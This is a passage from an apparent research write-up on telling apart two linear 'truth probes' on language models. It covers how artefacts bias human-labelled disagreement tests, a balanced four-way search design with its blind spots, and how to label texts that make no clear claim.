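The table compares this case with one where every artefact favours the wrong probe, as happens when only the right probe has a weight on j. In that case, p = 1 − q.

| Chance that an input is an artefact | Artefacts favour either probe at random | Artefacts always favour the wrong probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 6% |

Five labels work well if the artefacts are random and most splits are genuine. When 80% of the splits are random artefacts, increasing the number of labels from five to 25 raises the chance of choosing the right probe from 68% to about 85%. But if the artefacts always point to the wrong probe, extra labels make the wrong choice more likely.

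These figures also assume that the artefacts are independent, which is doubtful if they come from the same search method. If exactly four of the five inputs are independent artefacts, the right probe wins when at least two of the four favour it, which has a probability of 11/16 (about 69%). If all four share one artefact and favour the same probe, the chance falls to 50%. Labelling more inputs of the same kind does not help. If 20 out of 25 inputs share an artefact, the chance is still 50%.

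### Reliable labels without a winner

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that even reliable labels may not favour one classifier over another. They studied four image classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. They used an image generator and a search algorithm to produce 1,008 images that each made two of the classifiers choose different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories.

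The participants largely agreed with one another, and each person's choice matched the majority choice of the others who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. But on images designed to make a classifier disagree with a competing one, the classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Human choices did not significantly favour either classifier in any of the six pairs. The classifiers' match with people's choices stayed near chance even for images on which all the participants agreed.

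The method did not force this result, because it could have identified a classifier that categorised images as people do. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with realistic variation between people, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices.

On images designed to make other classifiers disagree, the same four classifiers matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Three of the six comparisons between them were statistically significant, whereas none were on the images designed to make these four disagree. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from weaknesses specific to the targeted classifiers. For truth probes, it may therefore be better to use labels on inputs found by the search to score newly fitted versions of each probe, as well as the two the search targeted.

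### A balanced design

The winner in the example with opposite weights depended on the starting statement and the direction of search, so a fair comparison should vary both. An earlier method, maximum differentiation competition, did something similar for models of image quality. According to Golan and colleagues, it changes an image to raise or lower one model's response while holding the other's constant, then does the same with the models swapped, which gives four kinds of change.

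For truth probes, a balanced design would start from equal numbers of true and false statements. Each statement would get two searches with the same computing budget, one for text that A classifies as true and B as false, and one for the reverse. The searches could edit the statement itself, and people would label the final text. The table shows which probe wins under four possible causes of disagreement, assuming A tracks truth and B tracks belief. A dash means the cause cannot produce the required split.

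| Starting statement | Target of the search | Opposite weights on j | Only A has a weight on j | Only B has a weight on j | Genuine split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | A true, B false | A | – | A | A |
| True | A false, B true | B | B | – | A |
| False | A true, B false | B | B | – | A |
| False | A false, B true | A | – | A | A |

With opposite weights, the two probes win equally often, and which one wins depends on the starting statement. This pattern reveals the artefact that would mislead someone who used only one kind of search. If genuine splits are easy to find, A should win in all four rows. For two of those wins, the search must change whether the statement is true. In the second row, for example, it must turn a true statement into a common misconception.

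Researchers should count failed searches as well as successful ones. Reznik and colleagues kept searching until they had three images for every combination of classifiers and categories. This was reasonable because people judged the final images, whose categories were not fixed in advance. But if a search for truth-probe splits changes only the surrounding text, each statement's truth value stays the same. Keeping equal numbers of splits from all four searches would then make any two probes tie, so the useful result is how often each search succeeds.

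The design has several blind spots. One arises when only B has a weight on j. A then wins whenever there is a split, just as it does when the splits are genuine. The two cases differ only in whether the other two searches succeed, and they might look the same because a token-by-token search could easily miss genuine splits in those rows. Separating them would require the tests from the previous section.

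If both probes have a weight on j but the weights differ in size, the results can also look as though only one probe has a weight. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for A and −0.5 for B. A's answer can change once j passes about 1.1 in size, while B's can't change until j passes 2. If j never exceeds 1.5 in size on any text, only A will make errors, and B will be right whenever the two disagree. The design also can't detect errors that both probes share.

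A stricter search could remove some artefacts before anyone labels them. In both face studies, the researchers trained several copies of each network from different starting weights. The search favoured faces for which one copy predicted another copy's responses better than any rival network did. A similar search for truth probes could fit each probe twice and maximise

min{s_A1, s_A2, −s_B1, −s_B2}.

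This score is positive only if both versions of A produce the answer "true" and both versions of B produce the answer "false". Like averaging refitted probes, this guards against weights that arise by chance but not against irrelevant weights that recur in every fit.

### Text with no clear truth value

Some searched texts will be neither true nor false. A string of fragments may make no claim, and other texts may make several claims or depend on missing context. A linear probe still classifies these texts, but no true-or-false label is valid for them, and the argument that exactly one probe must be right no longer applies.

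Forcing people to choose a label can make A or B look more accurate even when the split is an artefact. If they label all nonsense "false", every search for text that A classifies as true and B as false will favour B, and every search in the other direction will favour A, whatever the starting statement. Searching in both directions therefore exposes the bias, but using both true and false starting statements does not. Agreement between labellers doesn't rule out the bias either, since they may all follow the same convention.

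People who rated the digit images in 2020 could give every digit a probability of zero. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the researchers, explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that an image that looks like nothing to people reveals a weakness in both models. Labellers for truth probes need a similar option, such as "no clear claim". Texts with this label show that both probes give answers when they shouldn't, but don't help decide which probe tracks truth.

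If one of the four searches produces mostly nonsense, discarding those texts leaves it with few valid labels, and the overall majority depends mainly on the other three. Researchers should therefore report the number of wins, failed searches and unlabelled texts separately for each type of search.
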